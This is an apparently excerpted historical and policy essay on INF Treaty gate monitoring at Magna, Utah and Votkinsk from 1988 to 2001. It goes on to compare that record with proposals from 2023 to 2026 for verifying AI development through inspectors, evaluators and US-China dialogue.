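Secretary of State James Baker wrote to Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, to protest. Officials believed the letter was the highest-level complaint yet about the INF Treaty. The dispute came at a bad time, because the public had learned a week earlier that East Germany secretly held 24 SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. Moscow said it had handed them over before the treaty took effect. If so, the inspectors at Votkinsk could not have detected them.

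The Bush administration hoped to sign two more arms treaties with the Soviet Union that year, one on long-range nuclear weapons and one on conventional forces, and feared that conservative critics would use the two incidents against both. According to Lifflander, the Americans classified the Votkinsk incident as a treaty "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

### What the texts allowed

The Americans had the better case on the main issue, their right to image missiles inside the containers. The treaty's inspection rules allowed it, and the memorandum named CargoScan and described how to operate it. They also had a strong case for storing the images, because the memorandum provided for permanent storage at the portal.

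The Soviets had a better case on timing. The memorandum gave the two sides three months after installation to test the radiation detectors that would mark the edges of the image. The X-ray source was installed in January, so that period was still running on 1 March. The two sides also had to agree, when the Americans installed the machine, on criteria for judging whether it worked properly. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Soviets argued that some of the machine's technical features did not match the memorandum exactly, and they wanted to be sure that it would not photograph more of the missile than necessary.

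The memorandum took 18 months to negotiate and specified the length of an X-ray pulse in millionths of a second, but no clause established who decided that CargoScan was ready. The Americans treated their own tests as enough, while the Soviets held that both sides had to agree.

The Soviet decision to send the cars out is harder to defend. The memorandum let a car leave unscanned if the machine broke down and the Americans could not repair it within four hours, but not if the host had caused the fault. According to the Americans, the machine had no fault. The Soviets could have stayed strictly within the text by keeping the missiles inside the plant until the two sides finished the tests, but the factory would have faced more fines.

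### What settled it

The two governments sent experts to Votkinsk the following week. George Look, who represented the Secretary of Defense on the Special Verification Commission, led the Americans, and Lev Kokurin of the defence industry led the Soviets. The delegations spent five days going through the machine and its procedures with Peterson, Colonel Connell and Anatoly Tomilov of the Ministry of Defence Industry.

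The two sides agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could do under the memorandum. The Soviets then accepted that CargoScan was ready, and by the end of March the Americans were scanning missiles leaving the plant.

The official history does not list the changes, so it is impossible to say which side gave up more. Baker's letter made the dispute urgent, but the solution came from people who could stand beside the machine and go through its procedures together. The commission in Geneva had tried to settle everything on paper before the X-ray source arrived.

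### Leverage between the two sites

The treatment of the Soviet inspectors in Utah was a "significant issue" at Votkinsk from the first weeks, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Lajoie thought it useful that one agency could influence both sites. On the day of his status report, the Soviet Union was hosting 87 Americans, about twice the number of Soviet inspectors at American bases.

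This pressure worked well on living conditions. The memorandum provided for telephone lines, warehouses and temporary buildings at the gates "on the basis of reciprocity". It also gave each team a weekly trip to its embassy and required each host to pay for local transport. An official who refused a telephone line in one country could expect his own colleagues to go without one in the other.

Reciprocity worked less well in the CargoScan dispute. The official history records no American retaliation in Utah during the March crisis, and it is hard to see what would have helped. Letting trucks leave Hercules uninspected, the obvious reply, would have done Moscow little harm because the Pershing line was idle, and it would have put the United States in breach as well.

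The Soviets' unused right to install an X-ray machine in Utah had the stronger influence. The memorandum let them cancel the bargain over X-rays and install one, although its images had to be coarser than CargoScan's, with dots no smaller than 10 mm. If the Americans had insisted on seeing more of the SS-25 than the two strips, they could have expected the Soviets to ask for the same view of the motors Hercules was making.

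## 1991–2001: Russian inspectors, a second treaty and the end of monitoring

The Soviet government collapsed on 25 December 1991, while its inspectors were still living in West Jordan. Portal monitoring at both plants "continued as in earlier years", according to the Federation of American Scientists. Colonel William McNally of the Air Force had replaced Szatkowski as the American commander at Magna in September 1989 and stayed until June 1992, so he dealt with the Soviet team and then with the Russian one.

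The routine changed little after that. The Russian team rotated every month and the American team at Votkinsk every three weeks, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994). The agency reported that the break-up of the Soviet Union had not affected the monitoring at either gate.

### Who inherited the Soviet rights

The United States treated twelve former Soviet republics as successors to the treaty. It left out Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania because it had never recognised their annexation. All twelve had to obey the ban on missiles, but only six had sites that the Americans could inspect.

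In an interview that Budjeryn published in *Forgotten Parties to the INF* (2019), Ambassador Steiner, who had signed the 1989 memorandum, described how Washington handled the six successor states. Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan had one site each. The Americans offered not to inspect these sites if they stayed closed, and asked both countries to state that they did not intend to inspect the United States. Without that statement, either country could have claimed a successor's right to send inspectors.

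That left Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which agreed to divide the inspections of American sites among themselves. Votkinsk was in Russia, and the resident inspectors in Utah were now Russian, so the exchange of resident inspectors was still between two governments. If Votkinsk had been in Ukraine, Washington would have had to negotiate with Ukraine for access to the plant and might have had another country's inspectors in Utah.

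Steiner said the United States insisted on using all its inspection rights in the four countries because it "did not want to create any bad habits". All four also held long-range missiles, and a treaty on those was still waiting for ratification. The monitoring therefore had a second purpose after 1991, to maintain the practice of inspection for the next agreement. The monitoring could legally have ended early if Votkinsk had stopped assembling missiles for a year, but the plant kept assembling SS-25s and later their successor, the SS-27.

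### The plant changes hands

In July 1994 Hercules agreed to sell its aerospace division, including the Bacchus Works, to Alliant Techsystems, a munitions maker based in Minnesota. Alliant took control on 15 March 1995, paying $296 million and 3.86 million of its own shares (Foster, *Alliant Takes Over at Arsenal*, 1995). The Russians monitored Alliant's trucks for the last six years of the inspections.

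Alliant had never consented to the inspections. Deseret News' *Hercules selling off division* lists the conditions of the sale as a final contract, federal regulatory approval and a vote by Alliant's shareholders. Neither that article nor Foster's mentions the inspectors or a new agreement to admit them. Reporters could easily have missed a side letter between Alliant and the Defense Department, but the inspectors' access seems to have carried over when the plant changed owners.

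The government's legal position was, if anything, stronger with Alliant than with Hercules. Hercules could have argued in court in 1988 that no rocket maker expected Soviet inspectors at its gate, but Alliant bought the plant after inspectors had been there for almost seven years.

The buyer also had good reason to accept the inspectors. The Defense Department accounted for 83 per cent of its sales, according to FlightGlobal's *Hercules Sealed*. Its new president had run Hercules's aerospace business, and under the deal Hercules was to own 26 per cent of the combined company. A buyer with no defence contracts would have had much less reason to accept the inspectors, and the 1995 sale does not show how Washington would have dealt with such a buyer.

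### What the Navy paid

A lawsuit revealed that the government paid for the company's share of the work, which the American official history leaves unclear. Hercules and then Alliant had Navy contracts that let them charge the government for monitoring the inspectors' activities, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractors Will Pay U.S. $4.5 Million to Settle Allegations* (1998). The press release does not date the first contract. The visits and building work of early 1988 still suggest that the company cooperated voluntarily at first, but it was also paid at some point.

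P. Robert Pratt, a former employee, sued both companies in 1995 under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. He alleged that managers regularly told staff to charge more hours to military contracts than they had worked. The government joined the part of his case about the INF contracts. The companies settled in March 1998 for $4.5 million, of which Pratt received $900,000, and no court decided whether the allegations were true.

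Aviation Week's *Navy*, an undated notice, records a $7,169,419 award to Alliant at Magna for managing the treaty work, maintaining government facilities, training and supplies. The contract was "cost-plus-fixed-fee", meaning the Navy repaid the company's expenses and added a set profit. The money came through the submarine missile programme, one of the plant's customers. A contractor on those terms does not lose money by having inspectors at its gate, but it is tempted to overstate the work they cause, as Pratt accused his employers of doing.

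Contractors also got more help protecting their secrets than Hercules had in 1988. The Defense Department started a readiness programme in 1990 and put the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) in charge of it in June 1992, according to the agency's *A New Era in Arms Control*. The programme advised government sites and private firms on how to guard classified and commercial information during inspections.

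### START and its gates

On 31 July 1991, five months before the Soviet collapse, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which cut the two countries' long-range nuclear forces by about 40 per cent. It took effect on 5 December 1994, after Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had joined. Its rules for the plant gates differed in several ways from the INF Treaty's, so Budjeryn overstates the similarity in writing that START copied the earlier treaty's inspection language word for word.

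The main difference between the treaties was the purpose of inspecting a plant's gate. The INF Treaty banned a class of missiles, so inspectors looked for something that should never appear, while START allowed a limited number of long-range missiles, which inspectors helped count. Each SS-25 or SS-27 leaving Votkinsk carried its own identifying mark, which the Americans recorded, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*. The Defense Department created this agency in 1998 and folded OSIA into it.

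START did not permit X-rays. The agency does not explain why, but after the standoff of March 1990 Moscow had good reason to resist another imaging machine. The Americans also had less need for one. An SS-25 was legal under START, so they only had to confirm that a canister held a missile and record its mark.

In other respects the new rules were more generous. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* let the Soviet side install television cameras that measured passing vehicles, infrared and magnetic sensors, and a cable on the fence that signalled where someone had disturbed it. It still allowed measuring rods and tape measures.

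The rules on who could serve as an inspector show that governments worried most about resident inspectors, who lived beside a weapons plant for weeks and so had more time to spy than inspectors who left after a day or two. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* let a host reject an inspector for short visits only if that person was under indictment in the host country, had a criminal conviction, or had been expelled before. A host could reject a proposed resident inspector simply by finding the person unacceptable.

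START provided for gates at three plants, only one of them in the United States.

| Plant | Treaty | Resident inspectors | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magna, Utah (Hercules, then Alliant) | INF | Soviet, then Russian | July 1988 to May 2001 |
| Votkinsk, Russia | INF | American | July 1988 to May 2001 |
| Votkinsk, Russia | START | American | January 1995 to December 2009 |
| Pavlohrad, Ukraine | START | American | January to May 1995 |
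| Promontory, Utah (Thiokol) | START | None | Russia's right lapsed on 27 April 2001 |

The plant at Pavlohrad had assembled the SS-24, another long-range missile. The United States and Ukraine agreed to close the monitoring post there after five months. Thiokol, the private company at Promontory, did the final assembly of the MX, which the Air Force called the Peacekeeper. The Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001) confirms that Russia could have stationed a team at Promontory and never did. Russia's right to do so ended a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped making the missile.

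Russia's reasons are not on record, but money was probably one of them. An inspecting party had to pay for its own post, and the Russian government of the 1990s was short of cash. The two governments had equal rights, but Russia left one of its own unused while Americans stayed at Votkinsk.

Desert Fog is mistaken in claiming that the Russians went on using their buildings at Magna for START. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency names Promontory as the American site, and the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* states that no START monitoring took place at Magna. The error is understandable because both plants were in Utah and the Americans at Votkinsk did work under both treaties from the same compound. The two plants were also about to have the same owner. Early in 2001 Alliant agreed to buy Thiokol for $685 million and expected to complete the deal by the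 end of May, according to Deseret News' *Alliant to buy Thiokol for $685 million*.

### The last month in Utah

On 14 December 2000, the five countries still taking part in the Special Verification Commission signed an amendment that set out how to end monitoring at the gates. The right to monitor would expire at midnight on 31 May 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect. Nobody appears to have tried to extend that right.

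The last full rotation of inspectors took place on 4 May, under Colonel Andrei Fedorchenko, according to Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001). By then the Americans had relaxed the travel limits. Inspectors who once had to stay within 50 km could visit any national park in Utah, still with an escort.

Amy Fielding, who spoke for the American detachment at Magna, told Deseret News that relations had become more cooperative over the years, while the job of checking for Pershing motors had stayed the same. A spokesman for Alliant, which had hosted the inspectors since 1995, declined to comment, so the company left no public opinion of them. Hercules had left little on record beyond its unhappiness before they came.

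The plans for the final week included lowering the Russian flag at the plant on 28 May, signing the last monthly report and holding a ceremony in a West Jordan park, where a plaque commemorated the treaty. The inspectors were looking for charities to take what they would leave behind, and the Boy Scouts had already asked for some of it. The portal building and its two booths went into storage in Wendover, on Utah's western border. Desert Fog describes them as untouched, with the monitoring equipment still inside.

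At Votkinsk the Americans stayed on under START but lost the right to X-ray canisters, a right they had gone to great trouble to use. From June 2001 they relied on measuring each canister and inspecting it by eye. START expired in December 2009 and the team went home. Its replacement, New START, took effect in February 2011 and provided for no resident inspectors at any factory. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* attributes the differences between the two treaties' inspection systems partly to a wish for a cheaper and simpler system.

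### The thirteen-year record

Soviet and Russian inspectors watched the Magna plant for about 4,700 days. If traffic had stayed at the first year's 400 to 500 vehicles a week, about 300,000 would have entered or left. The real number was probably lower, because the company's Utah workforce shrank from about 4,000 in 1988 to 2,600 in 1994.

Published totals for the treaty's inspections conflict. In the U.S. Department of State's *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001), Steiner gives 540 by the United States and 311 by the other parties, a total of 851. Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001) gives 851 by the United States and 540 by Russia. Its editors seem to have listed the combined total as the American one and the American total as Russia's. Interfax's figures, 770 American and 440 Russian, match neither. Steiner's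 are the most reliable, since he had led the American delegation to the commission from the start. None of these totals measures the work at the gates, where a team might check dozens of vehicles in a day.

Neither government seems to have published the cost of the Magna gate. The known items are the $1.6 million that the Soviet Union paid for housing and the $7.2 million Navy contract. These exclude the inspectors' pay and flights, the fence, and the American escorts' salaries. Lajoie had about 30 Americans at Magna in the first year. If that number held for 13 years at an assumed $75,000 per person per year, the escorts alone would have cost about $29 million.

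No published account reports that inspectors found a banned missile or stage at either gate. Steiner's closing speech mentions no violation, although a diplomat would not raise one at a farewell ceremony. The strongest accusation at either gate was the American protest over unscanned missiles in March 1990, which Washington classed as an ambiguity. The governments have not released the treaty's notifications, and the commission met in private, so a minor finding could have stayed secret.

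When inspectors find no violations, how strongly that suggests none occurred depends on the gate and the year. At Magna it adds little evidence. Very likely no Pershing stage left the plant, but mainly because the United States had no reason to make one there.

Before March 1990, the Americans at Votkinsk had opened at most 16 canisters and would probably have missed a single SS-20 among the legal missiles. Once CargoScan was working, they could look inside every canister, so an SS-20 would have been hard to get past them. The portal rules did not cover smaller banned missiles such as the SS-23, so the Americans' failure to find one is almost no evidence that none passed through.

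Around 2000, Russia complained in the commission that the United States was violating the treaty with the Hera, a target missile that the Americans had built from the two upper stages of the retired Minuteman II to test missile defences. Washington replied that the treaty allowed this. The United States flew the Hera openly and the two governments disagreed only about how the rules applied to it, so no inspection at a factory gate could have resolved the disagreement.

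### The 9M729 and the end of the treaty

The INF Treaty ended over a US accusation that Russia had tested and then deployed the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile with a range above the 500 km limit. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave the required six months' notice, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Budjeryn points out that the withdrawal also freed Ukraine, the only other Soviet successor state that could build such missiles, from the treaty's limits.

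Gate monitoring had ended 18 years earlier, so it could not have caught the 9M729. It would very probably have missed the missile even if American inspectors had stayed at Votkinsk, because the treaty allowed gate monitoring at plants that assembled ballistic missiles. The 9M729 is a cruise missile, and Novator, a design bureau in Yekaterinburg, developed it.

Moving the missile to Votkinsk would not have helped much. The 1989 memorandum let inspectors look inside trucks there only if the cargo section was at least 14 m long, and cruise missiles of this kind are less than 10 m long. The stricter rule at Magna would have let inspectors open such a truck, but they were checking for an object 1.02 m across, and a cruise missile is about half as wide.

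Monitoring cruise missiles at a factory gate would have been harder. Russia admitted that the 9M729 existed but said it could not fly more than 500 km, a claim that inspectors could not check with a tape measure. An article in The Moscow Times (2018) suggested that Russia exhibit the missile to American experts, who could examine features such as the size of its fuel tanks while Russia covered anything unrelated to range. START had used exhibitions from the beginning. In September 1991 the Americans showed their B-1 and B-52 bombers to a Soviet team in Texas.

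An exhibition is weak evidence because the host chooses which missile to show and could bring one with a small fuel tank. Once experts had agreed what a legal 9M729 looked like inside, resident inspectors at the factory gate could have checked each missile against that description as it left, much as the Americans at Votkinsk used X-rays to check the length of the SS-25's second stage. Russia would have had to name the factory and let a foreign team live beside it, and the Americans would still have learned nothing about missiles made elsewhere.

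## 2023–2026: Proposals for foreign inspectors at AI firms, and who is inside them now

Nearly 22 years after the last Russian inspectors left Utah, researchers began to ask what arms control could teach governments that want to check each other's AI industries. They had to consider two very different kinds of site. An AI model like those behind chatbots is a file of numbers called model weights. A company produces the weights by training, which means running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months in a building called a data centre. The staff who write the code and test the results usually work in offices elsewhere.

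Some proposals for inspecting AI companies would put inspectors in data centres, some in offices and a few in both. Inspectors at a data centre would deal mostly with hardware, which they can count. In the offices they would be close to the code, the research plans and the people who know how everything works.

### Baker: visits to check the chips

The earliest detailed study is Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Baker believed that nobody had yet looked closely at nuclear inspections for lessons about AI. Most of his history concerns the International Atomic Energy Agency, satellites and the counting of missiles. One short section covers inspections at factory gates, describing 30 inspectors who lived near a plant and measured what came out of it. Baker does not name Magna or Votkinsk there, or mention that one of the plants belonged to a private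 company.

Baker's own proposal is that governments agree on rules for training large models, such as stopping training if a model becomes too good at cyberattacks. Mechanisms built into the chips used for training would help show whether a company had followed the rules. Inspectors would go to data centres to confirm that the mechanisms were in place and that nobody had tampered with them. These would be visits, since Baker compares them with the Atomic Energy Agency's inspections and estimates that they would cost about the same or less.

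Baker answers the likely objections by arguing that nuclear negotiators overcame problems at least as difficult. A government might not want to reveal where its data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. Companies would fear spies, and Baker replies that engineers first need to develop ways to check a chip without exposing its data and software. He grants that some people would still not want an inspector near their secrets, but answers that governments accepted this in the nuclear case. Hercules would have been a good example, because the secrets there belonged partly to a company.

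Baker also uses the INF Treaty to argue for starting with a limited system for AI and extending it once governments and companies are used to it. The two governments tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before they applied them to long-range ones, where the stakes were higher. The early history supports him, but START did without X-rays and New START had no resident inspectors, so inspections can also be scaled back over time.

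I put less weight on his summary of the record. Baker counts the INF system among the strongest ever used and reports that such systems had no known major failures and detected every known attempt at a serious violation. He reasonably includes satellites and spies in the system, so the record provides little evidence about resident inspectors. The Americans accused Russia of violating the treaty with the 9M729 missile long after their inspectors had lost the right to X-ray canisters at Votkinsk. The record also leaves out any violations that went undetected.

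Baker also thought in 2023 that governments would tolerate less expense and intrusion in checks on AI than in checks on nuclear weapons, because AI was a lower priority for them. He expected that difference to narrow if AI's risks became more pressing.

### Wasil: an option to stay

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten ways to detect a forbidden data centre or training run. Five of them need no permission from the suspected country, such as satellite images and tips from employees. Two depend on special features in the chips. The remaining three are inspections:

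- **Data centres.** Inspectors would check the chips' serial numbers against a declared list, read the logs of what the chips had done and look for tampering.
- **Chip factories.** They would estimate how many chips the plant could make, and examine samples for any features that governments had agreed to require.
- **AI developers.** A visiting team would review code, check whether the company was running the safety tests it had promised and interview staff.

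Wasil and colleagues say that an agreement could require continuous monitoring at data centres and chip factories, with inspectors present at all times. They do not suggest this for AI developers, whose laboratories inspectors would only visit. They also leave open how far inside a data centre the permanent team could go. At Magna the permanent team could not enter the plant at all, but a team that read chip logs would need to go inside.

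They cite START as the precedent for continuous monitoring and New START, with its 18 inspections a year, as the precedent for visits. They do not cite the monitoring at factory gates under the INF Treaty. START is less useful for judging how an American company would cope with inspectors, because Russia never used its right under that treaty to station a team at Thiokol's plant in Promontory.

Wasil and colleagues list ways to cheat against each method. A company could hide hardware, alter its logs or do the forbidden work in an organisation that had never registered as an AI developer. Inspecting the registered companies more closely would not catch the last of these. In a data centre, a room full of chips looks much the same whether it is training a forbidden model or a permitted one, and Wasil and colleagues concede that inspectors could probably detect forbidden training only if the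 chips kept logs. They rate their inspection methods as more robust than satellites, but they expect governments to find them intrusive.

### Why better checks can frighten people more

An August 2026 article in the American defence magazine War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation. Laboratories, cloud companies and the owners of large data centres would have to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving traces. A secretariat run jointly by the two governments would compare these records with lists of chips. If something looked wrong, it could ask for "managed access", a visit on agreed conditions, but no inspectors would live at the sites.

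The paper's main precedent is the 1963 dispute over inspections for a nuclear test ban, which predates the INF Treaty. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so checking a ban on underground tests required inspectors. Early that year Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Neither number was based on a technical calculation. The treaty the two sides signed that year left out underground tests.

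The article mainly argues that the problems of checking AI make each other worse. To confirm that a training run stayed under the limit, a monitor might want to know how many chips a company has, how they are connected and how busy they are. That information would also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and how a leading laboratory organises its work. Governments could reduce the reports to bare confirmations, but even a series of these might show the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Better AI tools for analysing the reports would catch more cheating but also extract more secrets, including from old reports in storage. The remaining uncertainty would give domestic opponents a reason to demand more checking.

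The author therefore wants a system that separates proof of compliance from all other information and lets the inspected side confirm what the other side has collected and kept. CargoScan's negotiators managed something like this with two narrow strips of X-ray image. The author thinks it is a matter of conjecture whether anyone can do the same for AI training against a determined government.

The scheme also assumes that both countries want warning of each other's progress more than they want secrecy. The author admits that a large enough lead in AI might give the leader a lasting advantage, and the leader would then have no reason to join. I think this is the most serious difficulty with the proposal, and no inspection technique would remove it.

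### Panda, Uppsala and the Safe AI Forum

The nuclear analyst Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who has also worked on nuclear weapons, published an essay on the same subject, *Trust, but P(verify)*, on 24 September (Panda 2026). They complain that writers on AI treat two different kinds of inspection as interchangeable. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme is civilian. Arms control inspections check that governments are keeping an agreement with each other, and have no standard form. Panda and McKeon call INF inspections "extremely intrusive" and contrast them with the worldwide network of sensors that detects nuclear tests.

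Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to strong verification have been political, both at home and abroad. They still want technical experts to start now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and they insist that dull questions of definition and procedure are critical. This is supported by the experience at Votkinsk, where the Americans arrived with tape measures because the experts had not settled the details. Panda and McKeon propose an "expert verification exchange", which falls far short of stationing inspectors at any site.

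In April 2026, Uppsala University brought together about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students to work with data on past treaties. In *Trust but Quantify*, a paper from that event, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how intensive verification was under different agreements and to draw lessons for AI. Such a measure is useful because "on-site inspection" can mean anything from a day's visit to 13 years at a factory gate.

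*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by twelve Chinese and Western researchers, is the most recent contribution. The Safe AI Forum published it on 24 November. It examines how governments could turn broad goals for AI into specific, checkable claims, and divides the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspectors would presumably belong to the oversight group, but the abstract doesn't mention resident inspectors and refers only to "past cooperation", without naming a treaty. Shih, Song and colleagues want to involve "industry practitioners" in testing the arrangements. In 1987, by contrast, the American and Soviet governments agreed to station inspectors at plant gates under the INF Treaty before they had formally told the companies.

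### The outsiders who test American models today

Some outsiders already have access to American AI companies, or a promise of it. None of them got it through an arms control treaty.

| Outsider | Legal basis | Whose people | Access | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The company's agreement | The British government's | Models before release, sometimes with safeguards off | Already testing |
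| European Commission | EU law | The Commission's, and experts it appoints | Models, and source code if needed | Power began on 2 August 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | The company's promise | An outside organisation's | Standing access inside the firm | Promised in September 2026 |
| Auditors under the White House accord | A voluntary accord | An outside auditor's | The company's internal controls | Accord signed on 29 September 2026 |

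The British institute, which the government set up in 2023, has the longest record. It has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on the companies' cooperation. The government's 7 September 2026 update on its AI plans listed no bill on the most advanced models that might change this. Testers of this kind give a model tasks and study what it does, so they do not need a copy of the weights.

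The access can still be deep. The institute has tested models from the American company OpenAI before their release, and companies sometimes switch off a model's safeguards for such tests. With the company's consent, a foreign government's staff can learn sensitive things about an unreleased American product. Britain's close alliance with the United States no doubt helps.

The European Commission is the only outsider in the table that does not need the company's consent. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, if a company has not supplied enough information to judge whether it has obeyed the law. The Commission can also evaluate them to investigate serious risks across the Union. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an online interface or other technical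 means. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The law applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe. It lets the Commission examine a model when it has grounds to, but does not provide for it to station officials at companies permanently. A company could avoid the law by leaving the European market, though that would be expensive. By late November 2026 the Commission had held this power for less than four months. It would normally ask for documents before evaluating a model, so it may be some time before anyone can judge how it uses the power.

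The embedded evaluators come closest to resident inspectors. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for its rivals, according to the news agency ANI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it. An evaluator with standing access could follow a model through its development, while a tester who arrives shortly before release sees only the finished model. But the companies made these promises voluntarily and could withdraw them, and the companies are unlikely to choose an evaluator who works for a rival government.

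The White House accord isn't binding either. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and its terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. An auditor normally checks whether a company follows its own procedures, not what its models can do. The accord is between American firms and their own president, so it gives foreign governments no access to the firms.

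The companies thus already admit a foreign government's testers, and in Europe they face a foreign regulator with legal powers, but neither represents the government that American officials worry about most.

### The American–Chinese dialogue

The United States and China have no agreement allowing either to inspect the other's AI companies. At the first meeting of their official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its controls on chip exports. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, judges that the meeting produced no meaningful progress.

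The current AI dialogue between the United States and China began in September 2026 as part of their economic and trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September that the first dialogue had taken place, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington the same week. They agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

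The Trump administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence." In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Chinese spokesman referred to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" and said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing the technology.

Neither the dialogue nor the incident channel has any means of verification or enforcement, as a later article in the same defence magazine, War on the Rocks (2026), points out. The article classifies both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. The closest Cold War equivalent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. It led in 1987 to permanent centres for exchanging warnings, and in 2016 Barack Obama used the link to warn Vladimir Putin about interference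 in the American election. New START expired in February 2026, and the article argues that such measures have some promise for AI, partly because there is little appetite for new arms control treaties.

A warning channel depends on each government to report its own accidents. Neither can check whether the other has left one out.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes him directly. He was talking about sharing methods, so each country would go on testing its own models and would not have to show the other the results.

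Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control.

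The written statements after the talks did not include the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump told reporters that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Inspectors would have nothing to check without those definitions.

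The United States and China still disagree over chips, as they did in Geneva. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and Beijing objected. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, Chinese negotiators can easily raise export controls in the same meetings. The Carnegie Endowment wants Washington to refuse any deal that trades chips for Chinese safety commitments.

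The two governments confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. That would meet the White House's deadline of "by November" only if the deadline included November itself. When the Safe AI Forum's paper appeared on 24 November, the round was three days away, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

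## How much of the Utah arrangement an AI agreement could copy

In May 2001, as the last Russian inspectors prepared to leave Utah, Amy Fielding of the American detachment told the Deseret News that 13 years of cooperation between adversaries had "shown this type of thing can work". She was talking about a missile treaty, but the same argument could be made for putting Chinese inspectors at an American AI firm and American inspectors at a Chinese one.

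The argument depends on four facts about Utah. The inspectors could have recognised the banned object if it had come through the gate. They could have done so without learning what the company needed to keep secret. The American government could get a private company to tolerate the inspectors. Each government hosted the other's inspectors, so each had a reason to treat its guests well.

### A stage fills a truck, and a model fits in a pocket

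The Soviet team needed only a rod and a tape measure because a Pershing II first stage was too large to leave except on a truck, through the one portal. It also had to leave eventually, because an army can't use a rocket stage that stays in the factory.

Model weights have no such minimum size. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up one terabyte if the company stores each parameter in one byte. A memory card that holds a terabyte weighs less than a gram, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second can send the whole file in about 13 minutes.

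Monitoring the network cable instead of the road would not help much. If a company sent its customers a billion answers a day, each about 4,000 bytes long, its daily traffic would be four terabytes, or four times the size of the weights. Sending out one copy of the weights in pieces over a month would add less than 1 per cent to that traffic, and encrypted pieces would look like the rest of it.

A company can run a forbidden model inside its own building and send out only the answers, so the weights may never need to leave. If the company does copy them, the original file stays where it was, and an inspector who counts what is left finds nothing missing.

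Size is also a poor guide to what a model can do. A harmless model and a dangerous one can be stored in files of equal length, whereas the two missiles at Votkinsk differed by 20 cm. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and AI has no equivalent. The paper is wrong that the warheads, rather than the stages, distinguished the SS-20 from the SS-25, but this doesn't affect its main point. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

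### Counting the chips instead

An inspector could monitor the computers that train a model. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because the most advanced models depend on it and governments can control where the hardware goes.

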